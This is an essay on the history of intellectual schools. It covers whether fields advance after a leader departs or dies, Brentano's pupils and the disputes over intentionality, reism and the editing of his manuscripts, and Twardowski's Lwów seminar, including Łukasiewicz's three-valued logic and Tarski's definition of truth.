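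The standard conjectures remain unproved in general, though there are partial results. In 1974 Katz and Messing used Deligne's theorem to prove one of them over finite fields, whereas Grothendieck had hoped to deduce that theorem from the conjectures. In 2021 Giuseppe Ancona proved the positivity claim for four-dimensional abelian varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of the doughnut curve. Others have found ways to do without the conjectures. Uwe Jannsen showed in 1992 that the simplest version of the theory of motives has one of the main properties Grothendieck wanted, whether or not the conjectures are true. In the 1990s Vladimir Voevodsky built a broader theory with many of the properties that mathematicians expect of motives, and used related methods to prove a conjecture of John Milnor's. Nobody has yet derived from it the full theory that Grothendieck had in mind. Much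 of this work had not been done in 1984, when Grothendieck was writing *Récoltes et semailles*.

### When a leader goes

After 1970 geometers combined general theory with more work on specific problems, such as the classification of varieties. From about 1972 they also worked with the specialists in automorphic forms whom the group at Bures had ignored. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Grothendieck's departure freed the subject.

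Young and Weimer (2021) argue for a general rule of this kind in *The Constraining Influence of the Revolutionary on the Growth of the Field*. To overturn an established view, they say, a thinker has to be stubborn and discount objections, including good ones. Success reinforces these habits, and the thinker then treats the next generation of dissenters the same way. The thinker also decides what counts as a proper question, so critics have to argue on those terms. In their view, progress therefore waits until the thinker retires or dies. Their cases are Freud, Darwin, the statistician R. A. Fisher and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Freud's secret committee of disciples is a clear case of orthodoxy, since its members promised not to depart publicly from basic doctrine before discussing it with the others.

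The Chomsky case has the most useful detail because he left and came back. He dominated the discussion of grammar at MIT in the early 1960s. When he left for a sabbatical at Berkeley in 1966, his younger colleagues became bolder and developed generative semantics, a rival theory that started from meaning. But a single absence can't show how much of this was due to his leaving and how much to a promising idea that was ready to be developed. Linguists also dispute whether the rival theory was progress. Young and Weimer present the article as an overview meant to make their thesis plausible. They picked four people who fit it, so their method can't show how many founders' departures made no difference or came too soon.

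Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the idea on American life scientists. Of 12,935 eminent researchers, they selected the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, they used software that compares topics and keywords to find related articles, which made up a small subfield. They measured how publication in these 3,076 subfields changed after the scientist's death, relative to 31,142 control subfields. The control subfields were built around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on journal, year, number of authors, citations and the scientist's age.

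These figures exclude the star's own papers. Publications by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent, while those by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6 per cent. Total output rose by about 5.2 per cent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish confidently from no change. Among papers by these non-collaborators, the number in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by nearly 40 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter barely changed. Most of the people behind this growth had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They addressed its central topics but drew on work from outside it.

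Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had blocked anyone. Only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that award federal health grants in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have preferred not to compete with a famous name. The effect was concentrated in subfields that lost a particularly eminent scientist. This is much better evidence than four biographies, and it supports part of Young and Weimer's claim, although the new papers mostly did not overturn what the star had taught. The study also found that output dropped among the people who had worked with the star, a harm that Young and Weimer leave out.

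The paper's evidence comes from another science, and it cautions against applying the results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. A laboratory may lose its grants and staff when its head dies, whereas Illusie needed a salary, a library and Tuesday afternoons for the seminar.

The timing in Grothendieck's case fits the rule badly. Deligne had begun to connect the school's cohomology with modular forms before May 1970, while Grothendieck was still at the institute and promoting his career. Deligne, who produced the 1973 proof, was Grothendieck's closest pupil, not a newcomer he had scared off. Meanwhile, some of Grothendieck's own projects stopped. Illusie regretted that Grothendieck never gave the seminar he had considered on abelian schemes, and thought that with more time Grothendieck would have defined the higher K-groups that Quillen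 found instead. The rule also fits Severi's case badly, since Zariski and Weil had rebuilt algebraic geometry abroad before he died in 1961.

A weaker finding from the life sciences bears more directly on research schools. After a star scientist died, fewer outsiders entered the subfield if its members worked on closely similar questions or mostly wrote papers with each other, or if the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. The differences between tight and loose subfields were not statistically significant, but they were in the same direction on all three measures. Few groups are as tight as a school in Geison's sense. If the pattern held in mathematics or philosophy, a school that lost its leader would open up less to outsiders than other fields do, because the pupils would still be there.

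## Brentano and his pupils in Vienna, Graz and Prague

Franz Brentano (1838–1917) taught philosophy from 1866 to 1895, first at Würzburg and then at Vienna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* calls him "a charismatic teacher". His pupils included Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, Alexius Meinong, who formed his own school at Graz, and Thomas Masaryk, who became the first president of Czechoslovakia. By the early twentieth century Brentano's pupils and their pupils held most of the philosophy chairs in Austria.

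Brentano's pupils learned his views mainly from courses, conversation and letters, and he kept changing those views until he died. In writing, they had a few short books and their lecture notes, while Grothendieck's pupils had thousands of pages to consult. The Weil conjectures also gave outsiders a way to judge the work of Grothendieck's school.

### Philosophy by the method of natural science

Brentano became a Catholic priest in 1864. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano (1838-1917)*, his tie to the Church complicated his career at the universities of Würzburg and Vienna. In July 1866 he qualified to teach at Würzburg by publicly defending a list of theses. The fourth was that "the true method of philosophy is none other than that of the natural sciences". Carl Stumpf, aged eighteen, met him at the defence and decided to attend his courses. Anton Marty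 came to Würzburg after reading Brentano's dissertation on Aristotle, and wrote in his diary that a new world had opened up to him.

Dewalque's *The Rise of the Brentano School* explains that the programme appealed to students because philosophy was in trouble. The German idealists had built systems meant to account for all of reality, and after Hegel's death in 1831 the success of the experimental sciences made these systems look like speculation. Brentano proposed that philosophers start from experience, take problems one at a time, and base logic and every other branch of philosophy on psychology.

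The experience Brentano had in mind was largely inner perception, people's awareness of their own thoughts and feelings as they occur. He held that inner perception is self-evident and cannot be mistaken. Relying on it was the weak point in his comparison with natural science, because nobody can inspect another person's thoughts the way a chemist can repeat another chemist's analysis.

Hugo Bergman, a pupil of Marty's, wrote a book in 1908 to defend the doctrine that inner perception is self-evident. Janoušek and Rollinger, in *The Prague School*, call the result meagre. Bergman could claim self-evidence only for the silent awareness that a mental act is taking place. To describe the act, a psychologist must turn attention to it, which requires memory, and memory can be wrong. When two psychologists gave different descriptions, the theory attributed the difference to an occasional lack of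 distinctness in inner awareness. Either side could say this about the other, so it could not settle the dispute.

Brentano left the priesthood in 1873 and became a full professor in Vienna in January 1874. The Austrian authorities did not recognise a former priest's right to marry, so he lost his chair when he married Ida Lieben in 1880. He stayed in Vienna for fifteen years as a lecturer. He could not supervise doctorates, so he sent his candidates to Stumpf or Marty. The ministry of education promised to restore him to his chair but never did, and in 1895 he moved to Italy.

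Brentano had also lacked the right to direct dissertations at Würzburg until 1872, so he could formally direct them for only about seven years of a teaching career of almost thirty. He gave his pupils a classification of mental acts and a way of arguing more than a list of topics, which left them freer to choose their subjects than Grothendieck's pupils were. Stumpf chose the psychology of sound and Marty chose language.

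### Two books out of six

Brentano's main work, *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, came out in 1874 and contains two of the six books he had planned. He worked on the rest until at least 1877 but never published it. Afterwards he published little apart from studies of Aristotle, a short book on ethics in 1889 and some lectures, but he left more than thirty thousand pages of philosophical manuscripts.

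Alfred Kastil, a pupil of Marty's who later edited Brentano's manuscripts, attributed Brentano's failure to publish to scientific patience. Binder (2019), in *Franz Brentano und sein philosophischer Nachlass*, calls this picture heavily stylised. He points to the long conflict with the Church and its legal allies, which used up much of Brentano's energy, to a growing reluctance to finish long texts, and to problems within the theory. Brentano had planned a single science of psychology, but in the 1880s he split it into a genetic part, which looks for the causes of mental events and depends on physiology, and a descriptive part, which lists the elements of mental life. Binder's explanation is more convincing than Kastil's because the manuscripts contain breaks and reversals, which we would not expect if Brentano had been gradually developing one doctrine.

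### Thinking of a golden mountain

Brentano's best-known doctrine is that every mental act is directed at an object, as loving is always loving something. Philosophers now call this feature intentionality. Brentano sorted mental acts into three classes: presentations, judgements, and acts of feeling or willing. In a presentation, something is merely before the mind. In a judgement, one accepts or rejects it, so to judge that there is no golden mountain is to think of one and reject it. Judgements and feelings always rest on presentations.

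Someone thinking of a golden mountain is thinking of something, and it is not what someone thinking of a centaur has in mind. But there is no golden mountain, so it is unclear what the thought is directed at.

In 1874 Brentano wrote of the "intentional inexistence" of the object, a medieval expression in which "inexistence" means existence *in* something. Many readers took him to mean that when we think of a golden mountain, the mountain exists inside the act of thinking. This gives every thought an object, but a golden mountain would have to be made of gold, and nothing in a mind is. It also makes true denials false. If the judgement "there is no golden mountain" rejects the object of the thought, and that object exists in the thought, then the judgement rejects something that exists and should be false.

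Kazimierz Twardowski, who entered the university in 1885, dealt with this in a thesis of 1894. He distinguished the content of a presentation, which is in the mind, from its object, which is what the person is thinking of. "Mozart's birthplace" and "the city on the site of Roman Juvavum" express two contents but have one object, Salzburg. He probably took the distinction from Alois Höfler's logic textbook of 1890.

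Twardowski compared thinking with painting. The phrase "a painted landscape" can mean the picture, which is canvas and paint, or the scenery that somebody has painted. In the same way, "the golden mountain I am thinking of" can mean the content, which exists and is not golden, or the object, which is golden and does not exist. Someone who correctly denies that the golden mountain exists is rejecting the object, and the content still exists. This view required Twardowski to hold that every presentation has an object, even when that object does not exist.

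### Meinong and Husserl

Meinong attended Brentano's courses from 1875 to 1878 and taught at Graz from 1882. He first broke with Brentano over the division of mental phenomena into three classes. In *On Assumptions* (1902) he argued that supposing something, as a reader of fiction does, is more than having it in mind and less than believing it. Brentano and Marty both rejected the new class in print.

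Meinong's theory of objects, which he set out in 1904, deals with anything that people can think of, whether or not it exists. Its main principle is that an object's properties do not depend on whether it exists. The golden mountain is therefore both golden and a mountain, although it does not exist. Meinong also distinguished existence, which real mountains have, from subsistence, which he attributed to numbers and to facts, including the fact that there is no golden mountain.

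The sharpest criticism came from outside the school. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that by the same principle an *existent* golden mountain must exist, since its description includes existence. Meinong replied that being existent is different from existing, and Russell said he could see no difference. In Russell's analysis, "the golden mountain does not exist" means that it is false that exactly one thing is both golden and a mountain, and no part of the sentence stands for a golden mountain. This handles the denial very well but helps less with Brentano's original question, because somebody who daydreams about a golden mountain makes no claim about how many there are.

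Husserl studied with Brentano from 1884 to 1886. In *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), he wrote that when someone thinks of the god Jupiter, Jupiter exists neither in the thought nor outside it. He held that a thought has the same character whether or not its object exists, because being directed at something is a feature of the mental act itself. The act's meaning determines what it is about, and different people's acts can share one meaning.

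In the same work Husserl attacked psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how people think. He argued that no survey of human thinking could show that a contradiction is false. This argument threatened Brentano's view that logic grows out of psychology, and Brentano defended himself against the charge of psychologism. Husserl at first still called his own work descriptive psychology in Brentano's sense, but he later insisted that pure phenomenology had nothing to do with recording facts about individual minds. A phenomenologist sets aside the question of whether a thing exists and describes it as it appears. The golden mountain, for instance, appears from one side, with a far side that one could imagine.

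### How Brentano took dissent

In August 1899 Brentano wrote Stumpf a long letter complaining that Stumpf had abandoned their common position and paid too little attention to important new ideas. In his reply, which Binder prints, Stumpf wrote that Brentano made it hard for his pupils to use these ideas by publishing only short sketches of them. He thought it "an unfair demand" that even so old a pupil should be convinced at once by a brief outline and then publicly defend a bold new thesis for Brentano. The reply had little effect. Twelve years later Brentano reissued part of the *Psychology* with an appendix of corrections.

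In his 1919 memoir, Stumpf again wrote that a pupil who used Brentano's ideas could cite only lectures and conversations, while one who had come to reject them had to argue against opinions that readers could not look up and that Brentano might since have given up. Servos suspected that masters pass on a map of the field more than a technique, and by Stumpf's account Brentano revised his map in private.

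Stumpf never broke with Brentano personally, though they had several serious crises. Husserl wrote in his memoir, as quoted by Dewalque, "I couldn't stay a member of his school". Brentano hardly read Husserl's books. He had operations for glaucoma in 1903 and slowly went blind, but *Logical Investigations* had already appeared. Masaryk wrote to Meinong in 1896 that he and Brentano had completely fallen out, over social and political attitudes as well as philosophy.

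None of these men depended on Brentano for a post by the time they disagreed with him in print. Stumpf ended up in Berlin, Meinong had Graz, Husserl taught at Göttingen, and Twardowski built his own seminar from the Lwów chair he took in 1895. Disagreement had worse consequences in Prague, where Höfler and Christian von Ehrenfels, who had both moved closer to Meinong, held chairs alongside Marty. Their relations with Marty's circle were often tense. Oskar Kraus, a pupil of Marty's, won Marty's vacant chair in 1916 after a struggle that was largely about keeping out Meinong's followers.

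### Marty's answer and Brentano's last one

Marty taught in Prague from 1880, and his students went on discussing his lectures over coffee at the Café Louvre, where Franz Kafka sometimes joined them. Binder names nine leading members of Brentano's first generation of pupils and counts only Marty as orthodox, though Marty also disagreed with Brentano about the golden mountain, a common example of something we can think about that does not exist.

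Marty asked what makes "there is no golden mountain" true. It cannot be a golden mountain, because there is none, and it cannot be something in the mind of the person judging, because correctness would then be subjective. He concluded that the non-existence of the golden mountain is itself a "non-real" item, which exists now but has no causal power, and that the judgement is correct because it conforms to this item.

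Marty explained thinking in a similar way. In a modern version of his example, Barack Obama is bigger than Napoleon, although Napoleon no longer exists, because Obama would be bigger if Napoleon were present. Likewise, someone thinking of a golden mountain is in a state that would match one if it existed. Marty's non-real items were fairly close to Meinong's subsisting facts.

Brentano had meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. In a 1905 letter to Marty he denied ever having meant that people think of something inside their own minds. A person who thinks of a horse, he wrote, is thinking of a horse, not of a "thought-of horse". In these years he also came to hold that only things exist and only things can be objects of thought, a doctrine known as reism. On this view there are red things but no redness. Words such as "redness", "existence" and "non-existence" look like names, and philosophers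 who take them for names invent objects to match. He thought this mistake had led Meinong into a kind of Platonism.

On Brentano's late view, when Anna thinks of a golden mountain, only Anna must exist, and the words "golden mountain" describe her. Ordinarily both sides of a relation must exist, so Brentano called thinking merely "relation-like", at least as Janoušek and Rollinger read him. According to an abstract reproduced in Corazzon's online bibliography, Hamid Taieb uses unpublished manuscripts to argue that Brentano eventually considered thinking a genuine relation even when one side does not exist.

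The puzzle remains, because if Anna's thought has neither an object nor a content, it is hard to say what distinguishes her thinking of a golden mountain from her thinking of a centaur. The Prague philosophers answered that she is aware of herself as thinking of one and not of the other, but this identifies the difference without explaining it.

The reists also had to explain true denials. In their analysis, someone who says there is no golden mountain means that no one could affirm one with self-evidence. But Brentano held that people have self-evidence only about their own mental acts and about axioms. No human can affirm Vesuvius with self-evidence either, so the analysis needs an imaginary judge who can.

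Brentano argued with Marty about all this by letter for years without converting him. Marty died in October 1914. Before Brentano died in March 1917, he persuaded most of Marty's former students to adopt his view over their teacher's. Kraus defended Marty's theory in 1914 and again in 1916, around the time reism became the official teaching of the orthodox group. Josef Eisenmeier was still defending Marty in 1923. The others had heard Marty's arguments for years, so the speed of the change suggests that Brentano's authority played a part, though Janoušek and Rollinger do not say so.

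### Editing the master

When Kraus asked what should happen to his manuscripts, Brentano replied in January 1916 that he was unsure whether publishing them was desirable, but that it would be better to do something like what Étienne Dumont had done for Jeremy Bentham. Dumont had made readable books from Bentham's half-finished drafts by combining notes from different periods, filling gaps and leaving things out.

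Around the end of the war, Brentano's son Giovanni, who owned the manuscripts, proposed in a letter to his uncle that they be printed as they stood, with a few words of comment, like the "papers" of English scientists. He accepted that few people would read them, but he feared that eager reworking would clarify some things and distort many others.

Kraus and Kastil published the volumes between 1921 and 1933, and Giovanni's fears proved right. The two editors treated the late doctrine as final and brought earlier texts into line with it. They also filled gaps with passages by other people or by themselves, often poorly marked. Where Brentano had dictated several versions of an argument, Kastil fused them into one, which Binder suggests calling "Kastilisation". In 1934 the editors' society in Prague said it had not photographed the Würzburg lecture notes because much of the material was only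 scholastic tradition and of less value for research. Janoušek and Rollinger advise reading some of the published volumes as evidence of what the editors believed.

In 1928 Kraus published what he called the third volume of the *Psychology*, which contained a solution to Bergman's difficulty about memory. According to this solution, when I notice a thought I have just had, the thought causes the noticing, and because I am directly aware of this causation, the noticing is self-evident too. Kraus admitted in a note that the theory came from what he wrote down after a visit in 1901 and that he could not find it in the manuscripts. In a 1908 letter to Husserl, unavailable to scholars until 1994, Brentano rejected the idea that later acts can grasp earlier ones in this way. Janoušek and Rollinger therefore think the theory was wrongly attributed to him. The question may still be open, since Binder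 describes something similar in Brentano's lectures of the 1880s.

Kraus did have the support of Brentano's letter, and he changed wording less freely than Dumont had. Sandmeyer (2019) describes an article in which Kraus attacked Husserl's account of Brentano's theory of time. In it, he also printed two letters that Marty and Brentano had exchanged in March 1895 and part of a lecture course by Marty, which readers could use to judge the quarrel. In the edited volumes, however, readers often could not tell whose sentence they were reading.

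### Did the lasting work come from the dissenters?

Husserl, Meinong, Ehrenfels and Stumpf each disagreed with Brentano about something he cared about. Husserl's phenomenology became one of the main movements in European philosophy, and philosophers still discuss Meinong's theory of objects. Ehrenfels pointed out in 1890 that a melody stays the same when it is transposed to another key, even though every note changes, and Stumpf's students in Berlin built Gestalt psychology on observations of this kind.

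But the division into dissenters and loyal pupils was partly drawn later. Binder places Franz Hillebrand outside the orthodoxy, yet Hillebrand's 1891 book develops Brentano's theory of judgement, and Brentano cited it with approval. The dissenters also owed their questions to Brentano. Husserl, Meinong and Twardowski all tried to explain what a thought is about when nothing corresponds to it.

Marty made the strongest contribution of the orthodox pupils. His 1908 book on general grammar and the philosophy of language divides expressions into those that mean something by themselves and those, like "of" or "not", that mean something only in combination. The first kind includes names, statements, and expressions such as requests that are meant to arouse feeling or will. These three types match Brentano's three classes of mental act. Marty held that people make statements to get the hearer to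 judge as they do. Georg Katkov, a pupil of Kraus's, later amended this view, arguing that the hearer must see not only that the speaker is making a judgement but also that the speaker takes it to be correct.

Marty's distinction gave reism its method of finding words that only look like names and rewriting sentences without them. Russell had also got rid of the golden mountain by rewriting sentences. The Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński arrived at reism independently, and learned how close his version was to Brentano's only when Twardowski and Katkov told him. As Twardowski's pupil he had a distant link to Brentano, but his case is still some evidence that reism was more than loyalty to the ageing Brentano.

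In 1937 Katkov argued that the value of a whole is not the sum of the values of its parts. He held that two equal goods of different kinds are worth more together than two of the same kind, and that a life that improves is better than one that declines through the same stages. A benefit to one person does not cancel harm to another. Copying a valuable individual increases the number of valuable things but creates nothing of greater value, just as adding more gold objects does not make the whole more golden.

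Kraus's students also disagreed with Brentano. Eberhard Rogge rejected the theory of noticing that Kraus had published in Brentano's name. He also found Brentano's claim that science proves colours and sounds to be absent from the physical world circular, because Brentano had already defined natural science as the study of a world unlike the one people perceive. Walter Engel questioned whether every mental act rests on a presentation, one of Brentano's most lasting convictions, and Kraus reported Engel's doubts fairly in his own book. Janoušek and Rollinger conclude that the group was less orthodox than Kraus's and Kastil's introductions suggest. They are right about the 1930s, though most of this criticism came from the third generation, long after Brentano's death.

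### The end in Prague

Masaryk, a pupil who had left the orthodox school, funded its institutions. For his eightieth birthday in 1930, the Czechoslovak state awarded him twenty million crowns, and he gave part of the money to Kraus and others for a Brentano Society and an archive. The society opened in 1931, attracted members abroad, including the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, and published four volumes of its members' work.

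The archive could work fully only until 1938. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Katkov fled to England, and Kraus, who came from a Jewish family, followed him. Dewalque writes that the two men took Brentano's manuscripts with them, but Binder writes that Giovanni Brentano, who lived in Manchester, had brought them to Britain before the invasion. The Bodleian Library in Oxford stored the manuscripts, and a small Brentano Institute existed there, with interruptions, until the late 1940s.

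Kraus died in Oxford in 1942. Rogge was shot on the eastern front. Engel's book never appeared, and only Kraus's short report of it survives. Emil Utitz, another of Marty's pupils, lived through the concentration camp at Terezín. Katkov found no proper post in philosophy and became a historian of modern Russia. In Austria, Kastil went on editing at Brentano's old summer house on the Danube until his death in 1950. His pupil Franziska Mayer-Hillebrand took over the work and kept his methods. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who brought Brentano's questions into English-language philosophy, still relied on Kastil's transcriptions for the volumes he edited.

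## Twardowski's seminar in Lwów

Kazimierz Twardowski (1866–1938) brought Brentano's idea of a scientific philosophy to Poland, and the school he founded became famous for its logic. He started teaching in November 1895 in Lwów (now Lviv, Ukraine), then the capital of the Austrian province of Galicia. His pupils learned a way of working from him but very few doctrines, so unlike Brentano's followers in Prague, they seldom had to choose between their teacher's views and someone else's.

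Brożek and Jadacki (2021), in *Kazimierz Twardowski’s Lvov Chronology*, trace the name "Lwów School" in print to 1913 and "Lwów–Warsaw School" to 1934. By 1934 its members taught in several Polish cities, so the school fits Geison's definition much less well than the seminar in Lwów does. Jadacki (2018), in *The Lvov-Warsaw School from a Bird’s Eye View*, still counts the Lwów–Warsaw School as one school because its members felt they belonged to it and shared a location, a descent and an outlook.

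### The seminar and its rooms

At Twardowski's request, the Austrian ministry of education set up a philosophical seminar in September 1896, the first on Polish land. It began work the next year, with a proseminar for beginners and a seminar for those who went on. Twardowski also lectured on logic, psychology, ethics and the history of philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski*, he updated these core courses, repeated them every four years, and gave less weight to specialised ones. He opened a reading room, put his private library there for the students, and often met them individually.

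After ten years, Twardowski sometimes had 200 candidates for the seminar and 2,000 people at his lectures. In 1904–05 his section of the Philosophical Colloquium, a discussion class, reached 112 members. He moved it to his flat and tried to limit it to 30, but about 50 came. In 1922 the seminar moved into the former Galician parliament, where it had a library, a reading room, a meeting room, an office for Twardowski and a room for assistants. Students could work there all day near their teacher and each other, much as chemists did at Giessen.

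Twardowski also built institutions around the seminar. He started the Polish Philosophical Society in 1904, a laboratory of experimental psychology in 1907 and the journal *Ruch Filozoficzny* in 1911. All this left him little time to write. In 1920 he signed a contract to produce a history of philosophy within two years but never delivered it.

Twardowski also sat on juries for essay competitions in the Warsaw journal *Przegląd Filozoficzny*. In 1906 one of the prizes went to his former doctoral student Jan Łukasiewicz, so the competition was hardly an outside check. But in 1910 the jury of another competition gave no prize because it found no entry good enough.

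Many of his students were women. Woleński (2023), in *Twardowski's Seminar Participants*, identifies nine students in a photograph of the last seminar, six of them women. National politics affected who came. In 1901 Ukrainian students who wanted to be taught in Ukrainian stopped Twardowski from giving a lecture, and in 1907 he joined a delegation to Vienna that defended the university's Polish character. Ukrainians later boycotted the university for several years, until 1925. Yet when he opened a class for beginners in October 1918, he noted that most of the students were Jewish or Ukrainian.

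### Clear style

In November 1919 Twardowski published a two-page essay, *On Clear and Obscure Philosophical Style*, that set out his standard for philosophical writing. He asked whether some philosophical questions are so complicated that even a clear thinker has to write about them obscurely. He doubted it, because some philosopher has usually written clearly even on subjects considered difficult. He therefore suspected that obscure writing comes from obscure thinking.

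To support his view that obscure writing comes from obscure thinking, Twardowski compared language with musical notation. Many people can imagine a tune without being able to write it down. He argued that thought and speech are much more closely connected, because we do our abstract thinking in words. Nobody has a clear abstract thought but fails to find clear words for it. When we struggle to put a thought in writing, we are discovering defects in it that we had missed. He concluded that readers need not work to guess what an obscure author means, unless they have other reasons to believe that the author thinks clearly or that the text is corrupt or hastily written.

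Twardowski's advice to skip unclear writers saves students a great deal of time, but his argument for it is weaker. A writer may be clear about a subject only because others spent decades clarifying it. In mathematics, the same rule would have excused readers from studying Enriques's argument with infinitely close curves, an argument Mumford later found nearly complete.

Jadacki (2021), in *Twardowskiego postulat klarowności w oczach antyirracjonalisty*, reprints Twardowski's essay on clarity and calls it propaganda and very unclear. Twardowski gives no examples, and he applies "clear" and "obscure" to fourteen sorts of thing, which Jadacki reduces to four: objects, problems, thoughts and words. Jadacki also thinks a reader can be at fault for not understanding a text. For example, the formula *Cpq*, in Łukasiewicz's notation, means "if *p*, then *q*". A reader who has not learned what *C*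 stands for will be baffled, but should ask rather than blame the author.

Some of Twardowski's pupils used the demand for clarity against their opponents, or had a reputation for doing so. Stanisław Leśniewski responded to texts he found unintelligible with a flat "I don't understand!" In Kraków, Roman Ingarden, who had gone from Lwów to study with Husserl, spread the picture of a school that silenced its opponents in this way. Woleński (1995) replied that he could not recall any text in which a member used the phrase to settle a philosophical dispute. His reply applies only to the school's publications, and people are more likely to say such things in a seminar than in print.

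### The worship of symbols

In his 1921 essay *Symbolomania and Pragmatophobia*, Twardowski also warned his own allies. Boruszewski (2015), in *Symbolophobia and Pragmatomania*, explains symbolomania as a tendency to treat symbols apart from their meaning and pragmatophobia as an aversion to the things symbols stand for. Łukasiewicz and Leśniewski were teaching logic in Warsaw when the essay came out.

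In the English version of *Symbolomania and pragmatophobia* (1979), Twardowski grants that some disciplines could not have advanced at all without symbols. When we calculate, we ignore what the symbols mean and rearrange them by rule. The result is still a row of symbols that somebody has to interpret.

Some readers took this for a veiled attack on symbolic logic itself. Jadacki (2021), in *Wkład Twardowskiego w rozwój logiki w Polsce*, rejects that reading based on an unfinished manuscript from 1917 or earlier. In it Twardowski demanded that a logical system describe the reasoning people actually do. The system should not force every judgement into a few fixed forms or replace inference with some other operation. Its rules should need no special training, since people forget rules that require it and then cannot check anything.

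Twardowski applied the same standards to Brentano's logic. Brentano had analysed "every man is mortal" as "there are men, and there are no immortal men", but Twardowski objected that this turns a simple affirmative judgement into a compound one with a negative part. He also saw symptoms of symbol worship in some of his pupils, who nevertheless went on to build systems that require much training to use.

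### Where the pupils went

The University of Warsaw reopened in 1915 with a staff drawn mainly from Lwów, and Łukasiewicz became its professor of philosophy. He and Leśniewski later held chairs in the faculty of mathematics and natural sciences. Tadeusz Kotarbiński took a philosophy chair in Warsaw in 1919. Tadeusz Czeżowski taught in Vilna, now Vilnius, and Zygmunt Zawirski in Poznań and Kraków. Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz, who had married Twardowski's youngest daughter, became a professor in Lwów in 1928.

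Leśniewski wanted to rebuild the foundations of mathematics to avoid Russell's paradox about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. He treated a class as a whole made of parts, as a heap is made of stones. Such a whole always counts as an element of itself, so the paradox cannot arise. Ajdukiewicz devised a way to check by arithmetic whether a string of words is a sentence. A sentence has the index $s$, and "and", which makes a sentence out of two others, has the index $s/ss$. For "*p* and *q*" the indices multiply to $s \cdot \tfrac{s}{ss} \cdot s$, which cancels to $s$, so the words form a sentence.

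Łukasiewicz's notation needs no brackets, because each operator comes before the things it joins, with *N* for "not" and *C* for "if … then". He derived all of ordinary propositional logic from three axioms:

- *CCpqCCqrCpr*: if *p* implies *q*, then if *q* implies *r*, *p* implies *r*.
- *CCNppp*: if *p* follows from its own denial, then *p*.
- *CpCNpq*: if *p*, then anything follows from not-*p*.

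Substituting *p* for *q* in *CpCNpq* gives *CpCNpp*. By *CCNppp*, *CNpp* implies *p*. The axiom *CCpqCCqrCpr* combines these two implications into *Cpp*, which states that *p* implies *p*.

Warsaw's logicians looked for the fewest and shortest axioms from which a logical system could be derived. This search gave students a stock of definite problems they could finish, which Morrell thought a school needs. Anyone who had learned the notation could check the answers.

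### A third truth value

Łukasiewicz discovered three-valued logic in 1918 while thinking about determinism. If the sentence "I will visit Warsaw next year" is already true or already false, it seems settled whether the visit will happen. He gave such sentences a third value, ½, between 1 for true and 0 for false.

He also wanted to express "it is possible that *p*". Ordinary logic cannot do this if the value of the whole sentence must depend only on the value of *p*, because some false sentences are possible and others are not, yet they all have the value 0.

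In his system, "not *p*" has the value $1 - p$, "*p* and *q*" has the smaller of the two values, and "*p* or *q*" has the larger. "If *p*, then *q*" has the value 1 when $p \le q$ and $1 - p + q$ otherwise.

| *p* | not *p* | *p* or not *p* | *p* and not *p* | if not *p*, then *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When a sentence can be open, with the value ½, "*p* or not *p*" is no longer always true. In 1921 Alfred Tarski, then a student in Warsaw, noticed that "if not *p*, then *p*" behaves as "possibly *p*" should, because it is true when *p* is true or open and false when *p* is false. On this reading, the old axiom *CCNppp* means that whatever is possible is true. It is no longer a law, because it has the value ½ when *p* is open.

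"I will visit Warsaw next year and I will not" has the form "*p* and not *p*" and ought to be plainly false, but the table gives it ½. Changing the table does not help, because "*p* and *p*" must have the same value as *p*, so two open sentences joined by "and" must give ½. The negation of an open sentence is also open, so "*p* and not *p*" gets ½ too.

Łukasiewicz at first believed that one could prove which of the rival logics correctly describes the physical world. Difficulties with this view later led him to treat logical systems more as formal structures with problems of their own, and as useful tools. Twardowski had warned against a similar approach. But the later work was sound. Mordechaj Wajsberg found axioms for the three-valued system, and Jerzy Słupecki showed how to extend it so that it can express every three-valued truth table.

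### Tarski defines truth

Tarski (1901–1983) took his doctorate under Leśniewski and also attended Łukasiewicz's and Kotarbiński's classes, so he was a pupil of Twardowski's pupils. In a book published in Polish in 1933, he defined truth for languages with an exact grammar.

Take a small Polish language about whole numbers that contains the sentence *Istnieje liczba parzysta*. A satisfactory definition must imply:

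"*Istnieje liczba parzysta*" is true if and only if there is an even number.

The left side names a Polish sentence, and the right side states, in another language, the condition under which it is true. A definition must yield one such statement for every sentence of the language. There are infinitely many, so Tarski could not list them and had to build sentences from their parts. But a part such as "*x* is even" is neither true nor false. He therefore started from satisfaction. The number 4 satisfies "*x* is even", for example, and 7 does not. When there are many variables, a sequence of objects, one for each variable, either satisfies the expression or does not.

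A sequence satisfies "there is an *x* such that *x* is even" if we can change its entry for *x* so that the new sequence satisfies "*x* is even". Changing that entry to 4 always works, so every sequence satisfies the sentence. Tarski defined a true sentence as one that all sequences satisfy.

Tarski's definition of truth is stated in a second, richer language, because in a language with a truth predicate for its own sentences one could write "this sentence is not true", which is true exactly when it is not. Tarski also proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths. The proof uses a diagonal argument, like the one for Suslin's set, applied to the code numbers of conditions that do not hold of their own code number.

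Logicians still use Tarski's account of consequence, in which a sentence follows from others if it is true in every structure where they are all true. This account became a foundation of model theory, the branch of logic that studies such structures.

### One seminar, many philosophies

Kotarbiński's reism was stricter than Brentano's, because it admitted only material things and excluded souls. He also denied that minds have contents, although Twardowski was best known for distinguishing a thought's content from its object. In 1929 Kotarbiński presented Twardowski with an honorary doctorate on behalf of his faculty in Warsaw, and in 1936 he gave a radio talk to mark his teacher's seventieth birthday.

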